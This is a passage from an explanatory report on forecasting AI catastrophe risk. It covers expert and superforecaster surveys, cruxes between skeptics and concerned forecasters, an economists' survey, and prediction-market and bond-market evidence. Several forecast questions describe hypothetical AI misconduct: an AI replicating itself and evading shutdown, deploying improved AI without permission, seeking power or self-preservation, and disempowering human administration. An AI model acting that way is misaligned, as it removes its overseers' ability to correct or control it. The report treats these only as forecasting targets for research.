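Much of the superforecasters' ranking depends on individual respondents. One of them gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Since 0.5% of 10% is 0.05%, half of this person's extinction risk came from futures in which the event occurs. The resulting share was 25%. The other seven gave the event an 18% chance on average, but three would not have changed their extinction forecasts if it happened, and one would have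 become less worried. Without the outlier's answer, the average share falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the event drops from first to fifth among the seven interview questions for 2030.

The respondent may not hold this view very firmly. Their answers gave the disempowerment question a share of 1.8% and the pathogen question 43% in the one-minute round, but 25% and 1.2% in the longer survey. Of these two questions, only the pathogen one was reworded in between.

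A single strong opinion also put the million-death disaster at the top. That event had done just as well in the screening, with a mean share of 6.82%, but the researchers dropped it because they ranked the superforecasters' snap judgments by the median, which ignores outliers. They used the mean in the final ranking, and the event came first. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that one unusual respondent in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but a ranking that changes this much with the choice of average is weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believe.

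The power-seeking event has broader support. When the researchers simulated other samples by redrawing from their respondents, it outscored the other events from the same period 87% of the time, against 67% for the million-death disaster. But after correction for the number of comparisons, no two events in either group had significantly different average shares, so the order of the events in the table is only suggestive.

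The screening was also a weak guide. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a superforecaster's scores in the two rounds was 0.03. All respondents gave the question about deep-learning revenue a share of zero in their snap judgments, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, but the million-death outlier probably accounts for much of that, since the lower-scoring questions had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.4. The colleagues who stood in for the experts did worse, and their rankings of the 2030 questions were negatively correlated with the experts' scores. The researchers had drawn autonomous purchasing at random from the bottom half, but it came second in the experts' scores among the events due by 2030. Some of the questions the researchers discarded might have done better than the ones they kept.

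### Against the popular questions

The study's main claim is that interviews produce more informative questions than those already on the platforms. According to the superforecasters, interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). The best platform question was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its share was 0.28%, and nine of the 13 interview questions had higher shares. Questions about whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster or an AI would generate a full-length film scored about zero.

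Without the outlying answer about disempowerment, the interview questions for 2030 would still average about six times the platform score. But the comparison also favors the interviews because the researchers selected most of the interview questions for their promise, while they chose the platform questions for their popularity with users, who weren't trying to predict extinction. The two questions drawn from the bottom half of the interview set give some idea of what the method produces without selection. They averaged 0.14%, about the same as the 0.12% average for the ten platform questions. Interviews may produce a few excellent questions without improving the typical one.

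Only the superforecasters took part in the full comparison, although most of the ideas came from concerned experts. The experts did rate two of the platform questions. One asked whether a machine would outscore at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour examination by 2040, and the experts gave it a share of 4.19%, higher than nine of the 11 interview questions they rated. A full comparison among experts might therefore have shown a much smaller advantage for the interviews, or none.

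### Four events together

Seven of the superforecasters took the survey of sixteen combined scenarios in early 2024. The scenarios covered every combination of four events happening or not happening. These events were the million-death disaster, administrative disempowerment, the power-seeking AI and the pathogen finding. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, with all sixteen adding up to 100%, and forecast the probability of extinction if that scenario occurred.

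The group's forecast would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Multiplying the four average relative risks from the earlier surveys would suggest an increase of about 1,400 times, which is impossible because it would push even a 0.25% forecast above 100%. Outliers inflated those averages, and the events overlap, since other events would be less surprising once AI had killed a million people. This was the study's only complete conditional tree. The experts' diagrams just place separately rated events side by side.

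The average starting forecast had also risen, from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94%, largely because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%. The researchers suggest that recent news or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused the increase. Both people had roughly quadrupled their forecasts although none of the four events had happened, whereas the superforecasters had said that a power-seeking AI would multiply their forecasts by 2.4 on average.

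### Cost and follow-up

The process took a lot of work and produced only a short list of questions. Experts were willing to suggest events but much less willing to rate them, which is partly why the samples were small. For future studies, the researchers recommend shorter interviews, one or two finished questions from each, and help from language models or paid crowds. Dai and colleagues followed part of this advice in September 2026, when they used language models to propose events and scored those events with market prices.

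No one appears to have repeated the interviews and ratings with a larger group. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a Metaculus series with questions on extinction, four leading events, and extinction conditional on each event, but few people have responded. The extinction question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), had 76 forecasters by October 2025, who put the chance at 2%. Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024) had 29 forecasters in September 2025, and its forecast had moved 20 percentage points in a week.

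Even fewer people have made public forecasts about administrative disempowerment. Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* stood at 7.9% in January 2025, with 16 forecasters. The same question on Manifold, where people bet play money, stood at 34% in December 2025, with five traders. Calculating information gain also requires conditional forecasts, and Manifold's market for these, *Conditional on the following events*, had only two traders by May 2026.

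A better test will be possible in 2030, when the first group of events is due to be settled. The researchers propose asking the participants for new forecasts of extinction then, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

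## Events that would narrow disagreement between camps

An event can be informative to two forecasters without bringing their estimates closer. If one at 1% and another at 20% both double their estimates, the gap between them grows from 19 to 38 percentage points. Finding events that would narrow disagreement therefore requires a different measure. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used the *value of discrimination* (VOD), the expected reduction in disagreement between two forecasters once they learn whether an event happened.

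### From two forecasts to one score

The calculation starts with how far apart the two people are now. Percentage points are a poor measure of this when one of them is close to zero. Suppose one forecaster is at 25% and another moves from 0.1% to 1%. The second now thinks the risk is ten times higher, but the gap has only shrunk from 24.9 points to 24. Rosenberg and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, taken in both directions. It shows how much each person's expected logarithmic score would improve if they adopted the other's forecast and the other was right. For forecasts a and b, the two improvements add up to

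D(a, b) = (a − b) × log₂(odds of a / odds of b)

where the odds of a are a/(1 − a). By this measure, the move from 0.1% to 1% removes 42% of the disagreement.

The next step is to calculate the divergence for each possible answer. The table shows the results for two study participants, under the aliases Blake (a skeptic) and Yael (who was concerned). The event is that an evaluator finds by the end of 2030 that AI has crossed the capability threshold described earlier.

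| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap (points) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| If the evaluator finds this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

Averaging the last two rows requires a probability for the event, and the two people disagree about that as well. Blake said 15% and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert both figures to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives a compromise probability, P*(C), of 22.2%. The score is then

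VOD = D(now) − P*(C) × D(if C) − P*(not C) × D(if not C)

For Blake and Yael, the expected divergence is 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33 = 1.55 bits, which is 0.09 bits (5.35%) less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a gap shrinking from 22.7 points to 21.48, which they calculate by reducing the gap by the same 5.35%. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the expected gap shrinks by only about one point with either method.

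### Why an event can push people apart

The score depends heavily on the compromise probability of the alarming result. With Yael's own 31.5% in the formula, the event would remove none of the disagreement, while with Blake's 15% it would remove almost 10%. Yael can't coherently expect to become less worried on average, and Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever the evaluator finds, so Yael has no reason to expect the two to converge. The score is positive only because the compromise probability is lower than Yael's, which means Yael would end up reassured more often than Yael expects.

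The same mechanism can make the score negative, and Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a *divergent crux*. Their example is whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will say by 2030 that they have halved their estimates of the risk. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if this happens and raise it to 33.8% if it doesn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gives the event a 20% chance and Claire 1%, which yields a compromise probability of about 5%. The event therefore probably won't happen, which would leave Riley more worried and Claire's estimate unchanged. The score is −10.33%, so their disagreement should grow by about a tenth.

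Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and to below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Whether it happens is a nearly perfect crux for them. Learning the answer would remove 99.3% of their disagreement, because they agree on how likely extinction is in either case and disagree only about how likely the growth is.

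### The adversarial collaboration

In the 2023 study discussed earlier, the two camps had eight weeks, in April and May, to look for events like this. The 11 skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended some of them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view before the two looked for cruxes.

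The medians barely converged, with the skeptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's falling from 25% to 20%. Even that small change had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to governments and the public starting to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could list the other's main arguments much as that group did itself.

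The participants and researchers proposed about 250 events. They turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and gave four questions about an hour each. The table shows the median answers for some of the questions due by 2030. Each camp's share is of the maximum, as defined earlier. The last column gives the median VOD, as a percentage of the initial disagreement, across all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

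| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Skeptics: chance | Concerned: share | Skeptics: share | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | **5.35%** |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without permission | 10% | 2% | 0.40% | 0.03% | 1.58% |
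| Computing needed for top performance falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | **1.15%** | 0.57% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| US adopts policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser | 65% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
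| Alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | **2.43%** | 0.00% | −10.33% |

The evaluator's finding, in either its ten-minute or its one-hour version, was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best event came first for only seven. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where the evaluator finds nothing and the concerned camp lowers its risk estimates a little. But the median concerned participant would lower their estimate only to 22.8%, because things could still go wrong in the remaining 70 years.

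The compromise probability largely explains the two ends of the table. The concerned camp thinks most of the alarming events are much more likely than the skeptics do, so it would move closer to the skeptics if those events didn't happen. It also thinks the policies are more likely, as is a change of mind among alignment researchers. If the skeptics are right that this good news isn't coming, the concerned camp will become more worried and the gap will widen.

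The camps had no leading events in common, except that each wanted to hear from its own peers. As in the conditional-trees study, the concerned group cared most about alignment and the skeptics cared most about concrete harm. The skeptics doubted that an AI could kill everyone and put little weight on theoretical arguments that it would try. Asked about alignment researchers becoming less worried, seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all.

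Six events had a median score of zero in both camps, including US economic growth of 4% a year and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. Some may have scored zero because of how the questions were worded. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this would not have changed the view of the median member of either camp. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

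Individuals usually had an event that scored higher for them than the group's favorite. The median share for each person's best event was 5.29% in the concerned camp and 9.53% among the skeptics. The forecaster described earlier, who would move from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%, illustrates the first figure. For the second, a skeptic at 1% might move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. These figures are somewhat too high, because the highest of more than 30 hurried scores will sometimes be a fluke.

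### A similar split among economists

Disagreement about AI's economic effects seems to have much the same structure. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both overall and assuming each scenario occurred.

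This design separates disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about what it would then do. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about the speed of AI progress. To test this, Karger and colleagues combined the forecasts into one distribution, as if by drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from that forecaster's range for that scenario. The *variance decomposition* divides the total spread of this distribution into four parts.

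In a made-up example, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. A second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. To isolate their disagreement about pace, the method uses the same pooled growth figures for both, 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without. The first forecaster's probabilities then imply average growth of 4.4% and the second's imply 2.8%. The variance between those averages measures their disagreement about pace. Their disagreement about effects is the variance between their growth forecasts for the same scenario.

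| Source of variance in growth forecasts | Two made-up forecasters | Economists, for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | **16.1%** |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | **0.3%** |

Unlike the made-up forecasters, who disagree mainly about the pace of AI progress, the economists disagree overwhelmingly about its effects. Their median growth forecast for 2030 is 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress, so even the fastest scenario adds only about a point. The middle half of economists give rapid progress a chance of between 6.7% and 20%. With about one point of extra growth at stake, that 13-point difference in probability changes the overall forecast by only about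 0.13 points. But if progress is rapid, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%.

This result has some problems. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those two will happen as disagreement about effects. That probably matters little for 2030, because the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

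The results for 2050 are less convincing because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts of how many adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 0.2% for disagreement about the scenario. But two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI systems 20 years later, and the method counts that difference as a disagreement about economics.

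The sample may also lack the people who expect the most extreme progress, so Cunningham could still be right about the wider public debate. But a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, gives some support to Karger and colleagues' finding. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the main sample did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

### Whether better events could settle the argument

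Both studies suggest that the next few years of AI progress are unlikely to end the disagreement. Progress can show who was right about the speed of AI, but many participants expect powerful AI and disagree about its consequences. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

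Learning the answer to a question that divides the camps can increase their disagreement. One such question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group put the probability at 15% to 75% and the skeptics at 0.1% to 11.2%, so the outcome would count heavily against one camp's forecasts. But ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less and four said neither. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close, and others that people can control powerful AI. The median pair of participants would disagree 5.34% more after learning the answer.

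Rosenberg and colleagues reply that better events may exist and invite readers to propose some. Most of the 250 ideas never became questions, and nobody forecast the risk given several events at once. Clearer wording might help too. If the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture one defying a powerful government, while a skeptic pictures something that only technically counts. They could seem to disagree about what the event implies when they are imagining different events.

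They also suggest that no single event is likely to close a large gap, because if one could, the camps would already disagree less. Their own example of Alice and Bob shows that this isn't quite right, since a large gap is compatible with a nearly perfect crux if the two sides disagree sharply about whether the event will happen. But it is hard to find such an event that would be resolved by 2030. The concerned camp would have to regard it as almost necessary for a catastrophe at any time this century, so that its absence would nearly eliminate their worry. None of the events in the study came close, although the participants spent eight weeks looking.

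Combinations of events seem more promising, especially those that test what happens after a capability arrives. For example, an evaluator might find that AI systems can evade shutdown, and ten years of widespread use might then pass without serious harm. That should reassure the concerned camp more than if no evaluator had found the capability, because the dangerous systems might then still be to come. For the economists, the equivalent would be several years of growth figures after AI had reached the level in the rapid scenario. Both would take much longer to observe than the events due by 2030.

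## Event weights read from market prices

The interviews and surveys ask people how much an event would change their minds, and people may be wrong about that. Prediction markets let us observe the change instead. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 24 cents suggests that traders put the probability at about 24%. If a market on U is open when an indicator event resolves, the change in its price shows how far the news moved the traders' forecast. Economists call this before-and-after comparison an *event study*.

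### Only one branch of history

Suppose the market puts U at 10%, an evaluator reports that a model has crossed the capability threshold, and the price rises to 16%. The information gain also depends on how likely the report was and what the price would have been without it. If the report had a 50% chance, its absence would have cut the price to 4%, and the information gain is 0.031 bits. If it had a 10% chance, its absence would have cut the price only to 9.3%, and the gain is 0.003 bits. Someone who sees only the rise to 16% can't tell these cases apart. The price in a second market on the report itself would give the missing probability, but most indicator events have no market.

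Dai and colleagues therefore give up on scoring single events and estimate the average over many. For each event, they take the price of U shortly before it resolves, p, and shortly after, p′. They then calculate either the *realized entropy change*, H(p) − H(p′), or the *realized divergence*, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new price from the old one. The two are related by

entropy change = divergence + (p′ − p) × log₂(p / (1 − p))

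For the capability finding with a 50% chance, the last term is −0.190 bits if the price rises to 16% and +0.190 bits if it falls to 4%. These values average to zero, as they must whenever the average of p′ equals p. The expected value of both quantities is therefore the information gain, so both are unbiased estimators of it. Only one branch of each event occurs, but over many events the branches should occur about as often as traders expected, so the average of either quantity approaches the average information gain.

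This works only if prices have no predictable drift. The usual argument is that traders who could tell a price was about to rise would buy until it had risen. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) states the argument's assumptions, that traders are indifferent to risk and that the interest rate is zero. Dai and colleagues checked for drift in 2,088 pairs of prices. They sorted the pairs into ten bands by the earlier price, and in every band the average later price was within one percentage point of the average earlier one.

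The main results use divergence, partly because it tends to be less noisy when price changes are small. It had the lower variance in 78 of the 121 simulated settings.

### The benchmark

CruxBench uses this method to test how well language models choose events. Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 Polymarket markets and kept 293, after removing those on sports, cryptocurrency and weather, near-duplicates, and those with little trading or little uncertainty. For each market, eight models read the same news articles (at most ten) and each proposed one event that should resolve within 30 days. Another model searched the news to decide whether and when each event had happened, and its verdicts agreed with human checks 92.6% of the time. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the event with its average in the 24 hours after. Events that the checking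 model couldn't settle scored zero, so vague proposals had no advantage.

| Source of the events | Realized divergence (bits) | Realized entropy change (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **0.016** | **0.017** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.010 |
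| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.199 |

The best model's events scored about twice as high as random moments but only an eighth as high as the best moment in hindsight. No forecaster could match the hindsight score, since the largest price jump in a month may be a surprise or a fluke. Measured in points, the price moved an average of 2.7 around Claude Opus 4.6's events and 1.9 around random moments.

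Three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin. But the researchers didn't correct for having tested eight models, and with a standard correction the results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 would no longer be significant. No model's entropy change was significantly better than random, and ranking the models by entropy change gives a quite different order, with GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of GPT-5.4. The two measures estimate the same quantity and should agree given enough data, so 293 questions are evidently too few to rank individual models with confidence.

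The overall trend is more convincing. Divergence scores correlated at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. In a second test, three other language models forecast the 293 questions with and without being told how a proposed event had turned out. Their Brier score, the average squared error of a forecast, fell from 0.198 to 0.176 when they were told the outcomes of Claude Opus 4.6's events. Events from all eight models reduced the error, and those from higher-scoring models generally helped more. GPT-5.4's events helped only modestly, perhaps because many were announcements or statements of intent, which can move a market without being strong evidence of what will happen.

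All eight models are older than the strongest current ones. For example, DeFi Rate, a site that tracks prediction markets, reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 models held the top places on a leading public leaderboard. The benchmark uses questions that have already been resolved, so the training data of a newer model might include the outcomes. A fair test of the newest models would need questions that are still open.

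### How wording and timing decide the score

In October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre, and Polymarket traders bet on whether any of them would be returned by December 31. When the French authorities announced the arrest of two suspects on October 25, the price rose from about 24% to 43%. Five of the eight models had proposed events that an arrest would satisfy, and each of those events scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's event required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the price had already adjusted, and the event scored 0.002 bits.

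Anyone deciding on October 21 what to watch for would have learned about as much from either question, because a charge implies an arrest. The market score measures only what is new when an event resolves, so it can be lower for an event just because a closely related one resolved first. Expert surveys measure how much people expect to learn from an event given what they know today, which is usually more relevant to planning.

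Wording often makes this kind of difference. Among pairs of very similar proposals that both included a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers. Of all very similar pairs, 24% had different yes-or-no answers.

A single market can also have a large effect on a model's average. In the market on whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, four models proposed events that resolved when the group announced its return, and each scored 0.50 bits. One of the four was Llama 3.1 8B, among the weakest models tested. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed an event about a court appeal and scored 0.05. A score of 0.50 on one question adds 0.0017 bits to an average over 293 questions, which is nearly as much as the gap between first and second place and about half of Llama 3.1 8B's margin over random timing.

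### Other reasons for a price to move

The method attributes the whole price change over the two days around an event to that event, which is an old problem in financial economics. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) illustrates it with the US stock market's reaction to the 2006 midterms. A simple study of election night might suggest that the Democrats' capture of the House cut share prices by over 2%. If the study also covered the news of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's resignation, it would show a rise of more than 2%. The paper's own estimate of the effect of the House result was close to zero.

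In CruxBench, the random baseline gives a rough estimate of unrelated price movement, which is 0.007 of the best model's 0.016 bits. Some of this could be noise, since divergence is never negative and a price that moves from 50% to 55% for no reason scores 0.007 bits. Temporary noise should largely cancel out of the entropy change, however, because it makes the earlier and later prices equally unreliable. At random moments, the average entropy change was no lower than the average divergence, which suggests that much of the baseline is real news about something else. Augenblick and Rabin use the same kind of comparison to detect overreaction.

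Events that traders have already anticipated cause the opposite error. Sometimes the information leaks. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge in bets connected with the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. More often, traders notice that time is running out. In CruxBench, 64.2% of events resolved "no", many of them only because the deadline passed. Suppose the capability finding has a 50% chance of arriving within 30 days, with the same chance each day. If it hasn't arrived by the last day, the market will already have fallen from 10% to about 4.3%, and it will fall only to 4% when the deadline passes. The method measures only that last drop of about 0.3 points, although the month without a finding lowered the price by 6 points in total.

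To remedy both errors, Snowberg and colleagues suggest tracking a prediction market on the event alongside the price it is supposed to affect. On election day in 2004, leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chances by about 30 percentage points, and US share prices fell 0.7%. That night his chances rose 65 points and prices rose 1.3%. Dividing the change in prices by the change in his chances implies that a Bush victory was worth 2.3% or 2.0% to share prices, and half-hourly data gave 2.1%. Without the prediction market, estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, depending on reasonable choices about when to start and stop measuring prices and how likely Bush was to win.

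The same approach could estimate the weight of indicator events before they resolve. In the capability example, U has a 16% probability with the finding and 4% without it, so every 10-point rise in the probability of a finding should raise the price of U by 1.2 points. This requires active markets on both questions, and news that moves both prices for other reasons would still distort the result.

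Thin trading is another difficulty. Polymarket's listed price can change without a trade, so Dai and colleagues gave less weight to prices with under $1,000 of trading nearby and carried the old price forward when nobody traded. As a result, an important event in a quiet market could score almost nothing. Traders may misjudge news even in busy markets. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) concludes from experiments and from betting and financial data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If traders on U do the same, market scores will overstate the importance of minor events and understate that of major ones.

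### Outcomes decades away

CruxBench's markets had all resolved by March 2026. For an outcome such as human extinction by 2100, the method has problems that more trading wouldn't fix.

One problem is that a bet locks up the trader's money until the market resolves. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it has a 60% chance of paying $1. The expected profit is 10 cents whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years a bond paying 4% would earn slightly more at much less risk. The problem is extreme for a market that resolves in 2100. Someone who thinks a 1% price for extinction is too high could tie up 99 cents until then to win one cent, while the same money at 4% interest would grow to about $18.

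Locked-up money also pushes prices toward 50%. At a price of 20 cents, betting on the event costs 20 cents and betting against it costs 80, so the people who would correct an inflated price have to lock up more money. Maresca cites a study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets that found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 points for distant events. Errors of that size would be far larger than the superforecasters' 0.25% estimate of extinction risk. They also create drift, because a price that starts too close to 50% must move away from it as the deadline approaches. The realized entropy change would include that movement even though it reflects no new information.

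Paying interest on open bets, as Polymarket and Kalshi now do, may make long-horizon prices more accurate. Maresca simulated markets with language models as traders and found that extending the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. But two years is much shorter than 75, and simulated traders may be more patient or more rational than people.

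Interest does not solve the other problem, which is that a contract paying $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner whenever it pays. A contract that pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives is worth the same as an ordinary $1 bond due that year, because the bond is also useful only to survivors, so the ratio of their prices would be the same whether investors put the risk of extinction at 1% or at 50%. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) derives the general result that the relative price of two assets paying out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still has value.

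*futarchy xrisks and near misses*, a forum post, disputes that this is the main obstacle. It notes that many catastrophes would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone, and cites the economist Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges, which would gain value as a disaster approached. Its greater concern is that people are irrational about such risks and that markets do little to correct this. Refuge tickets might make some bets on catastrophe possible, but ticket prices would also depend on how well people expected the refuges to work.

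Existing markets on AI mostly cover much nearer events. The contracts that DeFi Rate follows depend on which company's model tops a leaderboard within weeks. CruxBench excluded this type of question because the resolver had trouble finding the rankings. The forecasting column *Mantic Monday* lists whether AI will be misaligned among the questions that important disagreements depend on, and suggests that the big platforms may not have the right questions.

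### Bond and stock prices around AI news

Economists have instead looked for beliefs about advanced AI in the bond market, which is large and prices payments up to 30 years ahead. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. Either belief should reduce demand for long-term bonds and raise their yields, the annual returns lenders receive.

Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The declines often began before the release, possibly because outside experts had early access. The declines were concentrated around the 17 dates when Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer.

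To check whether this was chance, the economists compared the results with those for random dates in the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the fall was significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = .039) but not over 30 (p = .132). A second test, which allows for releases that influence each other's timing, gave weaker evidence (p = .080 and .150).

Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about whether AI will turn out well. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and unlimited abundance, because either would make future money worthless. It is also odd that faster AI progress should make either less likely. Andrews and Farboodi discuss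 other explanations, including that AI enriches wealthy households, which save more of their income and so buy more bonds.

The result also depends on which releases count. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the average over all releases was roughly zero. He points out that the original estimates imply that releases in 2023 and 2024 alone cut long-term yields by 1.5 points, from an average of around 4.25%, which seems too much.

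Stock prices provide evidence about a wider range of AI news, but not about AI's long-run outcome. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the companies most sensitive to AI earn higher returns, especially around model releases, but that an important part of the difference builds up between releases, which a study of release dates alone would miss. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to track news about AI risks and finds that investors price at least one of four kinds: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social or environmental harm. All four can affect a company's profits within a few years, which gives investors a reason to care about them that doesn't apply to extinction.

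## Language models as sources of events and conditional forecasts

Experts' limited time kept the interview and survey studies small, but a language model could forecast all 1,024 scenarios in a complete tree of ten events. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking FutureSearch's forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A rival company's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. At $8 each, forecasts for all 1,024 scenarios would cost about $8,200.

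### Writing questions in bulk

Language models can also do much of the operationalization, which took a team of eight in the interview study. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Models with web access turned these into 14,073 questions that would resolve by the end of 2025. Other models graded each question on quality, clarity and whether a model could resolve it. Keeping only questions with top marks on all three and removing duplicates left 1,499.

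An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the questions by hand. Three had no valid answer, which implies a failure rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. The models that settled the questions made four mistakes on the same 100.

These checks show that a question has a clear answer, but not that the answer matters. Outside forecasters who rated a sample accepted about three quarters of it and rejected most of the rest as trivial or uninteresting. The questions also resolved within about three months. Resolution rules are harder to write for something like administrative disempowerment, where nobody knows what form the event would take.

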